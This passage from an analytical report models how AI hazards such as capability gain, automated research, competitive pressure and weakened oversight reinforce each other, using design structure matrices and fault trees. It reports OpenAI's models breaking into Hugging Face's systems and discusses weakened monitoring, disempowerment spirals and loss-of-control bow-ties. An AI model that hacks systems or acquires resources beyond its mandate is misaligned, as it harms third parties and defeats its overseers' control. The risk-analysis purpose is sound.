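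Open-source projects help with that problem because they have no shared target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared code review at 224 organisations with AI projects in the first quarter of 2024, late 2025 and the first half of 2026. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its 2024 level for changes with detectable AI use and 46% for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. The decline may therefore have come mostly from the extra code, with reviewers putting in about as much effort as before.

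Some of their other results are less clear. Changes with detectable AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review, but weighting the data by contributor removes the gap. Bodkin and colleagues also have some interest in finding a problem, because they propose a remedy in which independent auditors question researchers about work they approved.

Other studies differ on how closely people read AI-written changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI without explicitly reviewing them. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than human ones, although people merged them faster. He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones. Reviewers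 may well read closely the AI-written changes they get to, since the mechanism in R→O only requires that they review a smaller share of the total.

There is less evidence from the AI companies themselves. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint. One automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, and another flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. It is unclear from this figure whether only those cases needed human attention or staff had no time to review more. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

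### Competitive pressure

Anthropic made a well-documented decision relevant to P→O in February 2026, when it dropped a safety pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Semafor reports that one executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement that Firstpost reproduces, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

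Companies rarely name competition as a reason for loosening a safety commitment, so the fact that one did makes the mechanism more believable. But this is one decision with several stated reasons, including, according to Semafor, a wish for more flexible responses than a single trigger for stopping. Competition is also a convenient explanation because it puts some of the responsibility on rivals.

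Dropping a promise to pause isn't quite the same as weakening oversight, either. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes regular risk reports and external review, which could improve the remaining checks. A stronger test of P→O would compare how long companies test their models shortly after a rival's release with how long they test them at quieter times. If the testing periods were the same, that would be evidence against the link.

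The evidence for the links between pressure and capability comes mainly from what companies say about themselves. Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which implies that competition is part of the reason it doesn't (P→G). It also argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who leads. These statements support the direction of P→G but don't show how much sooner a company trains a model because of a rival. G→P has a simple mechanism, since a better product threatens competitors, but investment could raise both capability and pressure without either causing the other.

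### Breaches and misuse

Much of the potential harm in the example comes from weakened oversight leading to a breach (O→S) and the breach leading to misuse (S→M), but these two links have the least evidence behind them. He and colleagues didn't count security incidents. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes to its own code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. Adding automated review could therefore make a company safer, but the result doesn't show that a company can safely remove its human reviewers, because the tool would have missed the other two thirds.

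The first half of G→M has better support. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, in a project meant to help defenders. Defenders then had difficulty fixing the flaws fast enough, and a criminal with a similar model could exploit them in the meantime. This establishes that capability creates an opportunity, but estimating how often criminals take it would require counts of attacks before and after such models became available.

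### The brake

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Ghaffary reported in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier work that summer. By September, the chief executives of both companies were publicly calling for a slower pace.

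This is some evidence for M→P, since visible harm came before real pauses. But OpenAI's own models did the hacking without any customer misusing them, so the case supports M→P only if companies would react the same way to a customer's crime. A pause in training also affects capability first, and it reduces competitive pressure only if rivals slow down too. If they don't, the company that paused falls behind and faces more pressure than before, which reverses the sign of the link.

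Rules are less certain than pauses. Ghaffary reports that President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new regulation. Other leaders preferred to let companies set their own pace. An analyst who relies on companies to pause assumes that someone notices the misuse, several companies respond at about the same time, and they don't resume until they have fixed the problem. The theft of a model might go unnoticed, because the thieves have every reason to keep quiet.

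### Could these loops become catastrophic?

Some people who study AI risk think that loops like these could end in catastrophe without any single dramatic failure. One version of the argument concerns structural risk, which comes more from the situation people are in, such as a race, than from one person's mistake or malice. Every company in the example could respond reasonably to its rivals, and all of them could still end up checking their models less.

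Another version is the "disempowerment spiral", in which a threat weakens people's ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang that intimidates witnesses and bribes the police becomes harder to prosecute, which leaves it freer to intimidate and bribe. A response can weaken because people no longer understand the problem, can no longer act on it, or can't agree to act together. On this view, the point of no return may come well before the worst harm, while things still look manageable. The spiral matches a dependency in Gleirscher's framework, in which one active risk factor prevents the mitigation of another.

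Applied to an AI company, the argument is roughly that as models take over more of the research, people read less of it and gradually lose the skill to judge it. Serious flaws then get through, including flaws in the tools meant to find them. By the time anyone notices, the company depends on the models too much to work without them, and competition makes stopping too costly.

Researchers and companies have observed parts of the early steps. Models do more of the work, and at one software company people read a smaller share of it. On the loss of skill, Bodkin and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which AI assistance left developers with a poorer understanding of a programming library they were learning. This is the relevant kind of effect, though far less severe than an expert reviewer losing the ability to recognise a dangerous change.

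The later steps are conjecture. The flat revert rate is weak evidence against the claim that less reading leads to more serious flaws. The 2026 pauses also suggest that the companies could still notice a problem and stop, at least for a while, which an organisation far into such a spiral could not do. Supporters of the argument could reply that flaws may stay hidden until models are more capable, and that the companies may not be able to pause next summer even though they could last summer.

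Much of the disagreement is about whether automated review can replace human review. If automated review catches most of what people would have caught, the spiral stops early, because the company has changed its oversight without weakening it. But if the reviewing model shares blind spots with the model that wrote the code, both may miss the same flaw. A company could test this by planting known flaws in its code and comparing which ones people and models find.

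### Grading the links

The grades below rate the evidence for each link, not its importance. "Partly measured" means someone measured the effect, but in a related setting or with a stake in the result. "Reported" means the people involved say the effect happened or give it as a reason for what they did. "Argued" means the mechanism is plausible but the evidence doesn't yet show the effect. No link here has a higher grade, which would require measurements at AI companies that rule out the main alternative explanations. An "argued" link should stay in the diagram if the harm could be severe, perhaps as a dashed arrow. The delays are assumptions for the invented company.

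| Link | Sign | Delay | Best evidence | Grade | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G→R | + | Days to weeks | Claude's share of Anthropic's code and research, self-reported | Partly measured | Better models arrive and staff delegate no more than before |
| R→G | + | Months | Anthropic says its research is faster, though not twice as fast | Reported | Automation grows but models improve no faster than they otherwise would |
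| G→P | + | Weeks to months | Mechanism only | Argued | Rivals keep their schedules after a competitor's advance |
| P→G | + | Months | Companies say they can't slow down alone | Reported | Companies train new models at the same rate when competition eases |
| R→O | + | Weeks to months | Human review fell from 89% to 68% of changes in He and colleagues' study, with no rise in the share of reverts | Partly measured | Human review, or an equally good substitute, keeps up with the volume |
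| P→O | + | Weeks to months | Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pause pledge | Reported | Testing is just as thorough right after a rival's release |
| O→S | + | Months or longer | Mechanism only | Argued | Breaches are no more common where fewer people review changes |
| S→M | + | Days to months | Mechanism only | Argued | Thieves don't use stolen models, or gain nothing over public ones |
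| G→M | + | Weeks to months | Models can find serious vulnerabilities quickly; how often criminals use this is unknown | Argued | Attacks become no more frequent or damaging as models improve |
| M→P | − | Weeks | OpenAI paused some training after its own models broke into Hugging Face | Reported, sign uncertain | Companies ignore visible misuse, or one pauses and its rivals speed up |

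## Building a design structure matrix and finding the loops

The invented company's ten links fit in a drawing, but with thirty or forty hazards, the arrows would cross so often that nobody could trace a loop by eye. A design structure matrix (DSM) holds the same information in a square table with the same items on the rows and the columns. A mark in a cell means that one item affects the other. Each cell stays readable however many links the table holds, and a computer can search the table for loops.

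Don Steward coined the term "design structure matrix" in the 1960s, when he was using such tables to solve systems of equations. Two equations can be solved in order if only one depends on the other's answer, but they have to be solved together if each depends on the other. In 1981 Steward applied the idea to design work. The designers of an engine and of its cooling system, for example, may each need the other's figures, so one of them has to start from a guess and redo the work later. Hazards in a feedback loop have the same structure, because no order puts every cause before its effects.

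### Which way to read the table

Authors disagree about whether the rows or the columns hold the causes. *Potential Applications of DSM Principles in Project Risk Management* (Marle and Vidal, 2008) puts causes in the columns and effects in the rows, whereas graph theorists usually put the start of a link in the row. The tables below follow Marle and Vidal, so a hazard's column shows what it affects and its row shows what affects it. The link from automated research to weakened oversight (R→O) is therefore a mark in column R, row O.

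An analyst who reads someone else's matrix the wrong way round reverses every arrow. This is hard to notice because a reversed loop is still a loop, so the loop groups stay the same. But causes and effects are swapped, so in the six-hazard example, misuse could look like the source of the trouble and capability gain like its result. Checking one link whose direction is obvious is usually enough to catch the mistake.

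### Filling in the cells

After listing the hazards, the analyst asks of every ordered pair whether a rise in the hazard in the column, with nothing else changed, would make the hazard in the row more or less likely or severe. Six hazards require 30 answers. A register with 42 risks would require 1,722, or more than 57 hours of work at two minutes each. An analyst with that many risks would probably merge near-duplicates first, or ask each risk owner only about their own risks.

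The words "nothing else changed" exclude indirect effects. A well-informed engineer who was asked whether capability gain affects security breaches would probably say yes, thinking of the path from G through R and O to S. The analyst has already marked those three links, so marking G→S as well would count the same effect twice. The extra mark wouldn't change which hazards can reach each other, but it would inflate any later calculation of strength.

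Marle and Vidal check each link by recording it from both ends. If the owner of one risk names a second risk as a cause, the owner of the second should list the first as a consequence. They investigate and resolve every mismatch. In the invented company, the head of model review might name release deadlines as a cause of weak oversight, while the person who follows the competition never mentions oversight. The two would then have to talk, and their conversation may be as useful as the matrix entry they agree on.

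An empty cell could mean that someone considered the link and rejected it, or that nobody considered it. Writing 0 for a rejected link and a question mark for a disputed one lets later reviewers tell the difference. The diagonal cells, which pair each hazard with itself, usually stay empty, but defining hazards too broadly can hide a loop there. If the company had merged capability gain and automated research into one hazard called "AI progress", the loop between them would have been hidden in a single diagonal cell.

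The table below shows nine of the ten links, with the hazards in alphabetical order. It leaves out the disputed link from misuse to competitive pressure (M→P) for now.

| Effect ↓ Cause → | G | M | O | P | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G** capability gain | – | | | X | X | |
| **M** misuse | X | – | | | | X |
| **O** weakened oversight | | | – | X | X | |
| **P** competitive pressure | X | | | – | | |
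| **R** automated research | X | | | | – | |
| **S** security breach | | | X | | | – |

### Finding the loop groups

The analyst next works out reachability, meaning which hazards each hazard can affect directly or through others. To do this by hand, the analyst reads down a hazard's column, notes what it affects, reads down the columns of those hazards, and continues until no new hazards turn up. Weakened oversight leads to a security breach, which leads to misuse, and the search stops there. Automated research leads to G and O, and through them to every other hazard and back to automated research.

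| Start | Affects directly | Affects through others | Returns to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | R, P, M | O, S | Yes |
| R | G, O | P, S, M | Yes |
| P | G, O | R, S, M | Yes |
| O | S | M | No |
| S | M | None | No |
| M | None | None | No |

Two hazards belong to the same loop group if each can reach the other. Capability gain, automated research and competitive pressure therefore form one group, and the other three hazards stand alone. The group contains two loops, G–R and G–P. Automated research and competitive pressure have no direct link, but they belong to the same group because each can reach the other through capability gain. For a register with thousands of entries, a computer can find all the groups almost instantly using an algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972, which runs in time proportional to the number of hazards and links.

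If the analyst treats each loop group as a single item, no loops remain between the items, so they can always be ordered with causes before effects. Reordering the rows and columns this way gives the following table.

| Effect ↓ Cause → | G | R | P | O | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **G** | – | X | X | | | |
| **R** | X | – | | | | |
| **P** | X | | – | | | |
| **O** | | X | X | – | | |
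| **S** | | | | X | – | |
| **M** | X | | | | X | – |

In this order, a mark below the diagonal represents a forward link, and a mark above it represents a backward one. The alphabetical table had five marks above the diagonal. This one has two, R→G and P→G, both within the loop group, and no other order has fewer. Putting R and P before G, for instance, only replaces those two backward links with G→R and G→P. Someone who needs a one-way diagram has to set some of these links aside, which is called tearing in the DSM literature.

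The order also serves as a work plan. The company should estimate G, R and P together, because each estimate depends on the other two. It can then estimate O, S and M one at a time, in that order, without revising earlier estimates.

### What one disputed cell changes

Adding M→P changes this plan completely. Misuse now affects pressure, pressure affects capability, and from there every hazard is in reach, so all six form one loop group. The company can no longer settle its estimate for capability before it looks at misuse. The new link also adds three loops to the two that were there before:

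- P→O→S→M→P, in which pressure weakens oversight and the resulting breach and misuse ease the pressure
- P→G→M→P, in which pressure speeds up capability gain, which makes misuse worse
- P→G→R→O→S→M→P, which passes through all six hazards

All three loops are balancing if M→P is negative and reinforcing if it is positive. The previous section graded the sign of M→P as uncertain. A table of X's would look identical in both cases, so it is better to write plus and minus signs in the cells.

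At least one other link matters as much as M→P. The next table shows how the loop groups change when the analyst removes one link at a time from the full set of ten.

| Link removed | Loop groups that remain |
|---|---|
| M→P | G, R and P together; O, S and M alone |
| P→G | G and R together; P, O, S and M together |
| G→R | G, P, O, S and M together; R alone |
| O→S or S→M | G, R, P and M together; O and S alone |
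| R→G, G→P, R→O, P→O or G→M | All six together, as before |

The links from oversight to breach and from breach to misuse had the least evidence, and both appear in the upper part of this table. R→O had some of the best evidence, but removing it does not change the groups because pressure also weakens oversight. An analyst with a week to gather evidence would learn more about the loops by studying O→S than R→O.

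### Adding strengths

A mark looks the same whether the effect is faint or overwhelming. To show the difference, the analyst can replace each mark with a weight, which is how much the row's hazard rises for each unit rise in the column's hazard. Suppose the company measures each hazard and expresses changes as percentages of that hazard's usual level. A weight of 0.5 on G→R then means that a 10% rise in capability gain leads to a 5% rise in automated research.

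Let **T** be the table of weights, **s** the list of direct changes that come from outside the six hazards, and **x** the list of total changes once every effect has worked its way through. Each total is the direct change plus whatever the other hazards pass on:

**x** = **s** + **Tx**, so **x** = (**I** − **T**)⁻¹**s**

Here **I** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding up the effects round by round, as **s** + **Ts** + **T**²**s** and so on, gives the same answer if the effects shrink toward zero over successive rounds.

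Considering G and R alone, suppose G→R has a weight of 0.5, R→G has a weight of 0.4, and a new training method raises G by 10%. R then rises by 5%, which raises G by another 2%, which raises R by 1%, which raises G by 0.4%, and so on. The total rise in G approaches 12.5%. The loop gain, the product of the weights around the loop, is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the loop multiplies the original rise by 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

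With weights of 0.9 each, the loop gain is 0.81 and the multiplier is about 5.3, so the same training method would end up raising G by about 53%. When the gain is close to 1, small errors in the weights change the multiplier a lot. Raising both weights from 0.9 to 0.95 nearly doubles it, to about 10.3, whereas adding 0.05 to each weight in the weaker loop raises that loop's multiplier only from 1.25 to 1.33. The evidence on any of these links is far too rough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.95.

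If the gain reaches 1, each round is at least as large as the one before and the total has no limit. The formula can still produce a number. With weights of 1.2 each, the gain is 1.44 and the multiplier is about −2.3, which would mean that an advance in capability reduced capability. The analyst should therefore check the spectral radius of **T**, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, before trusting the result. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which effects grow or shrink from one round to the next in the long run, and the rounds add up to a finite total when it is below 1.

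Loops that share a hazard need to be checked together, because their gains add. Suppose G–R and G–P each have a gain of 0.6. Either loop alone would multiply an initial rise in G by 2.5. With both active, each rise in G causes a further rise 1.2 times as large, so the total grows without limit.

A balancing loop has a negative gain. A gain of −0.2 gives a multiplier of about 0.83, so the loop absorbs a sixth of the original change. A gain of −1.5 gives a multiplier of 0.4, which is misleading because the successive rounds are 1, −1.5, 2.25 and so on. The swings widen, as when a company reacts too strongly to each incident and then relaxes too much. The spectral radius test also detects this case. The formula doesn't include delay, so the total could take a month or twenty years to build up.

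The method can also show whether the dispute about M→P matters. The weights here are invented: 0.5 for G→R, 0.4 for R→G, 0.3 for G→P, 0.2 for P→G, 0.4 for R→O, 0.5 for P→O, 0.3 for O→S, 0.5 for S→M and 0.4 for G→M. The table shows the total change in each hazard after a direct 10% rise in capability gain.

| Hazard | No M→P link | M→P reduces pressure (−0.3) | M→P raises pressure (+0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
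| Capability gain | 13.5% | 13.0% | 14.0% |
| Automated research | 6.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| Competitive pressure | 4.1% | 2.2% | 6.2% |
| Weakened oversight | 4.7% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Security breach | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Misuse | 6.1% | 5.8% | 6.5% |

The link that doubled the size of the loop group changes misuse by less than half a percentage point in either direction. It has a much larger effect on competitive pressure, which is almost three times as high in the last column as in the middle one. With these weights, the head of customer safety could ignore the dispute, but it would matter to whoever plans the release schedule. Larger weights might change that, so it is worth repeating the calculation with several sets of weights.

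### Why expert scores are not weights

Few companies have the measurements to calculate weights, so they may ask experts to score the links instead. Marle (2010), in *Using DSM Approach to Manage Interactions Between Project Risks*, describes two ways to do this. Experts can rate each link on a ten-level scale, or compare links in pairs and say which matters more.

Ratings on a scale rank links by strength but don't give their absolute strength. Suppose the experts give both G→R and R→G an 8. Dividing by ten gives weights of 0.8, a loop gain of 0.64 and a multiplier of 2.8. Dividing by twenty gives weights of 0.4 and a multiplier of 1.2. The experts' ratings give no reason to prefer either divisor, but the choice determines whether the loop looks alarming or trivial.

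Paired comparisons have a different weakness, which is that they can rate a link as strong just because there is nothing to compare it with. Marle and Vidal use the analytic hierarchy process, which turns such comparisons into numbers. For each risk, people compare its possible causes two at a time and do the same for its possible effects. A calculation converts the answers into relative values and combines the two sets into one strength per link. Analysts usually scale the values so that those for all the causes of a risk add up to one. In the six-hazard example, weakened oversight is the only cause of a security breach, and a security breach is the only effect of weakened oversight. O→S would therefore get the highest possible strength, although it is one of the links with the least evidence.

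In *Interactions-based risk network simulation for project risk prioritization*, Fang and Marle (2010) go further and treat the resulting values as probabilities. In their study of a stage musical, the link from bad set, lighting and sound design to a cancelled or delayed first night has a value of 0.327, which they interpret as a 32.7% chance that the first problem causes the second. But judging that one cause matters more than another doesn't establish how often either leads to the effect.

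Asking for the weight itself is better. The company could ask its reviewers how much the share of unread changes would rise if automated research grew by 10%, and record a range instead of a single figure. The answers might still be poor guesses, but they would estimate the right quantity, and the company could find errors by comparing them with its own logs.

### A musical and a tramway

Franck Marle, Ludovic-Alexandre Vidal and Chao Fang have done much of the work on applying the DSM to risk registers. In *Modelling Risk Interactions to Re-Evaluate Risks in Project Management*, Fang, Marle and Vidal (2010) say the purpose is to help managers make more reliable decisions. Their projects are unrelated to AI, but the registers look much like the invented company's.

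They object that existing tools each show only one kind of connection. A register lists risks as if they were independent. A tree can show several causes and consequences, but only for one central risk. Fang and Marle add that Bayesian networks need a lot of data and an acyclic diagram. Marle illustrates what these tools miss with an example from the development of a car. A technical fault in one component caused a delay and extra cost, so the project saved money elsewhere in the car, which caused more delays. The redesigned component also had a different mass, which forced changes to the safety components and added further cost and delay. Eventually the problem came back to the component where it had started.

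The musical, staged in Paris, had a register of 20 risks and a budget of €60,000 before salaries. Fang and Marle built the matrix with the help of experts and then simulated the project 10,000 times. Each risk had a "spontaneous" probability of occurring without being triggered by another, and each link had a probability that one risk would trigger the next. A risk could occur more than once in a run, so the simulation produced frequencies rather than probabilities.

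They also calculated a "criticality" for each risk. Before the simulation, this was the risk's probability multiplied by its gravity, a score for how bad it would be. After the simulation, it was the total gravity of everything that happened when only that risk could start by itself. Marle's paper on a tramway gives the rankings, although the inputs match the musical's register. Here are five of the 20 risks.

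| Risk | Spontaneous probability | Simulated frequency | Criticality rank, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget | 0.500 | 0.807 | 2nd → 1st |
| Too little communication and advertising | 0.500 | 0.771 | 1st → 4th |
| Unsuitable ticket price | 0.360 | 0.364 | 3rd → 2nd |
| Poor communication within the team | 0.011 | 0.529 | 15th → 12th |
| Low cast motivation | 0.001 | 0.469 | 19th → 17th |

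The original register listed low cast motivation as negligible. In the simulation, it occurred almost half as many times as there were runs, nearly always because something else had gone wrong first. Almost nothing in the matrix leads to a bad ticket price, so its frequency barely changes, but a bad price causes so many other problems that it rises to second place in criticality. A producer who took these results at face value would work on the price directly, but would try to raise motivation by addressing whatever was lowering it.

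These results warrant some caution. The experts scored likelihood on a scale up to ten, and Fang and Marle used a curve to convert the scores to probabilities. Going from a score of 2 to 3 multiplies the probability by eleven, while going from 7 to 8 multiplies it by only about 1.4. A different curve could have produced a different ranking. When they reran the simulation with optimistic and pessimistic values for the spontaneous probabilities, they found that the ticket price could rank above the low budget in some circumstances. The link strengths, which came from the paired comparisons, are arguably less reliable than the spontaneous probabilities. The main limitation is that the simulation only shows what follows from the experts' estimates. Testing whether the new ranking predicts trouble better than the old one would require comparing both with what later went wrong, over many projects.

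The tramway was a much larger project, in a city of 750,000 people. Marle studied a register of 42 risks with 12 owners, some of whom had a single risk and others more than ten. When he looked for loop groups, he found one big block and several isolated risks. The six-hazard example gave the same result once M→P was included. This result is probably common, because a new link can merge groups but never split one. When one block contains most of the register, managers learn that the risks affect each other, which they may already have suspected, but not which owners should meet.

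Marle instead clustered the risks into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them, accepting that some links would cross from one group to another. Only about 30% of the tramway's risks were grouped as they had been in the company's own six classes, such as financial, technical and contractual. Most of the interactions were therefore between risks of different kinds, which people in different departments would normally handle.

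He suggests giving strongly linked risks to the same owner. In the invented company's original register, this would have put weakened oversight and misuse under one person, who would have noticed that the incident team was borrowing reviewers. The drawback is that one owner may have to manage very different risks, and someone who understands model review may know little about fraud. Marle and Vidal list managing such a diverse group among their main difficulties, along with the time it takes to estimate the interactions.

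### Loops among AI agents and AI companies

Two papers from 2026 apply the same kind of graph to AI. The items are software agents in one and organisations in the other, so neither paper provides a DSM of catastrophic AI hazards. The difference in how they handle loops is still instructive.

In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a live inventory of the AI agents at a financial institution. The inventory links one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails a test, the system blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In a simulation with 17 agents and 15 links, one agent's failure blocks six others and leaves the remaining ten running.

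The framework requires the graph to be acyclic because its blocking rule can allow two outcomes for a loop. The rule blocks an agent if anything upstream of it has failed or is blocked. If two agents use each other's output and neither has failed, the rule is consistent with both running, but also with both being blocked, since each would then have a blocked agent upstream. Such a pair could keep each other blocked indefinitely after engineers repaired a fault elsewhere.

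Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that real systems often contain loops, for instance when agents correct their own work. They handle this by "unrolling" the loop, listing a separate copy of each agent in it for every pass, up to a fixed maximum. This works like dating the variables. But the 17 agents in their simulation had no loops, so its clean result doesn't show whether unrolling works.

A fixed maximum number of passes makes sense for software because the program that runs the agents can stop them after the last pass. Nobody can stop competition between companies after three rounds, so an analyst who unrolls a hazard loop is choosing how much of the effect to leave out. For the loop with a gain of 0.2, three passes give a multiplier of 1.24, nearly the full 1.25. For the loop with a gain of 0.81, they give about 2.5, less than half of the full 5.3.

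In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) set out to record relationships between organisations, including those that form cycles. They used a language model to extract these relationships from news articles, press releases and company blogs published since November 2022. After filtering, their graph has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links, such as investments, purchases and partnerships. They note that no organisation in a cycle is clearly upstream or downstream of the others. They interpret cycles as feedback loops, some healthy and others possibly signs of circular financing, in which company A invests in B, B in C, and C in A.

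One of their examples links OpenAI, G42 and the investment firm MGX. G42 is a founding partner of MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI and G42 are partners in a data centre project in the United Arab Emirates. This is a cycle in the graph, but a hazard analyst would need to know more before calling it a feedback loop. The graph represents every symmetric relationship as two arrows, one in each direction, so any partnership, such as the last link, forms a small cycle by itself. The documents behind the three links date from March 2024, July 2026 and May 2025, and links that held at different times may never have worked as a loop. It is also unclear what the loop would amplify. Money that returns to its source can inflate valuations, but an investment followed by a building project need not amplify anything.

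The map may be more useful for finding common causes. Among companies with established ties, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of total relationship strength. If many AI developers depend on the same few suppliers, a security breach at one supplier could expose them all at once without any developer affecting another. This figure also needs some caution because Cen and colleagues started their search from 36 model developers, and their coverage is densest around those companies.

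## Handling a loop in a fault tree or other one-way diagram

A design structure matrix can represent a feedback loop, but many safety reviewers expect a fault tree, which can't. A fault tree shows the causes of each event below it. In a feedback loop, an event eventually turns up among its own causes, and the analyst has to decide what to write when it reappears.

### How the trees work

The top event of a fault tree is the unwanted outcome, and the gates below it show how causes combine to produce it. An OR gate is true if at least one input is true, and an AND gate is true only if all its inputs are. The tree ends in basic events, which the analyst doesn't break down further.

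Suppose the invented company chooses "thieves copy a model" as its top event. This happens if an employee sells access, OR if the company's code has a flaw AND nobody reviews it. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {employee sells access} and {flaw, no review}. If the three basic events are independent and have yearly probabilities of 1% (employee sells access), 20% (flaw) and 30% (no review), the second cut set has a probability of 6% and the top event has a probability of about 6.9%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests using minimal cut sets to decide which paths to quantify and mitigate first.

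An event tree, which branches forward in time, can start from a company's decision as well as from an equipment failure. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model that can write convincing phishing messages. The tree then branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether critical infrastructure is compromised.

A bow-tie diagram puts a fault tree on the left and an event tree on the right, with one critical event in the middle and safety barriers on both sides. One bow-tie for losing control of an AI agent lists rapid self-improvement among the causes and "AI acquires new resources" among the consequences. If those resources included computing power, they could speed up the self-improvement, creating a path from the right side back to the left. A standard bow-tie has no arrow for this. The analyst could describe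 the path in a note, but any probabilities calculated from the diagram would not account for it.

### Solving the loop between capability and research

The loop between capability gain and automated research is small enough to solve by hand. Let G mean that the company's models improve faster than planned this year, and R that the company automates more of its research than planned. Each event has an independent starting cause. A new training method (g) could produce G, and an order from management (r) could produce R. The company may also put its capability gains to work in research (m). Then:

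G = g OR R

R = r OR (G AND m)

An analyst who draws the tree for R has to put G below it, then R below G, then G again, and never reaches the bottom. Substituting the first equation into the second shows where the trouble is:

R = r OR (g AND m) OR (R AND m)

The last term makes R a cause of itself. Dropping that term gives the smallest consistent solution, in which neither event happens unless a starting cause led to it:

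R = r OR (g AND m)

G = g OR r

Suppose the probabilities are 0.1 for g, 0.05 for r and 0.5 for m. The probability of R is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.0975. The table compares this with two other ways of ending the tree.

| What the analyst does | What causes R | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the link from G to R | r | 5% |
| Deletes only the R that reappears below G | r, or g together with m | 9.75% |
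| Treats the R that reappears below G as true | r, or m alone | 52.5% |

Deleting the whole link removes the loop, but it also removes the non-circular path from a new training method to more automation. Doing so cuts the estimate almost in half.

The last row comes from a second solution to the same equations. If m is true while g and r are false, the equations reduce to G = R and R = G. The two events can then both be false, or both be true with each holding only because of the other. The chance of m without either starting cause is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 42.75%, which is the gap between the last two rows.

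Even the smallest solution keeps only the paths by which the loop can start. Once R is true, further rounds of the loop don't change its value. A loop that adds a quarter to the original capability gain therefore produces the same tree as one that multiplies it fivefold, although their loop gains in the matrix would differ. The tree also contains no dates, so its result is the same whether a round takes a week or a year. Giving each event a date, as in the time-sliced models of the next section, restores some of this information but makes the diagram much larger.

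### Circular logic in nuclear plants

Nuclear safety analysts have dealt with this problem for decades under the name "circular logic" or "logical loops". It arises because a plant's support systems depend on one another. For example, a diesel generator may power the fans that cool the room it stands in. Each system's fault tree looks normal by itself, and the loop appears only when analysts join the trees.

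Such loops are common. Jung, Yang and Ha, in *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis*, report 2,650 of them in the core-damage tree for two reactors at Ulchin, South Korea. *Identifying and resolving circular logic in fault trees* (2013) reports that analysts created or changed about seventy connections between support systems to break every loop in another model.

Analysts traditionally break each loop by finding a weak dependency in it and drawing a separate tree without that dependency. Jung and colleagues cite an engineering standard that advises against breaking a loop in a way that makes the plant look much safer or much more dangerous than it is. This advice is hard to follow without already knowing the plant's actual risk. Jung and Han (2005), in *Development of an analytical method to break logical loops*, warn that inconsistent manual breaks could be a major source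 of uncertainty in the whole analysis.

Yang, Han and Jin, in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*, show how a manual break can go wrong. Their sample plant has five loops among four systems, including one between electric power and service water, which carries heat away. Service water needs power. Power fails if service water fails and the backup for it fails too. They solved the loops in three ways:

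- The manual method replaced the looping trees with simplified ones.
- An iterative method began by assuming that no support system depended on another, then updated every equation with the results of the previous round until nothing changed.
- An automatic method expanded the tree from the top and deleted each path that returned to an event above it.

The last two methods gave identical results. In one of their cut sets, a disturbance at the plant coincides with failures of emergency power, the instrument air system (which service water also needs), and the backup for service water. The manual method gave the same cut set without the instrument air failure. Without that failure, nothing has stopped the service water, so its backup shouldn't matter. Power and service water could only have failed because of each other, as in the second solution from the G–R example, but this time in a real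 engineering problem.

Yang and colleagues call these results "nonsense cut sets". The cut sets overstated the importance of the backup and understated that of the power system's own hardware, so a plant that used them to schedule tests might have tested the wrong equipment. The researchers assumed the failure rates and were promoting their own automatic method. They concede that manual breaks don't always give wrong answers.

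If we iterate on the G–R loop starting from "neither event has happened", the first round gives G = g and R = r. The second gives G = g OR r and R = r OR (g AND m). Further rounds change nothing, so this starting point leads to the smallest solution.

### When the smallest solution is wrong

Jung and colleagues use the definition of a cut set to justify deleting the returning term. They write a loop as X = a + bX, where the plus sign means OR and bX means b AND X. Every cut set in a makes X true by itself, but those in b do not, because they leave X = X, which holds whether X is true or false. Jung and colleagues therefore reduce the solution to X = a.

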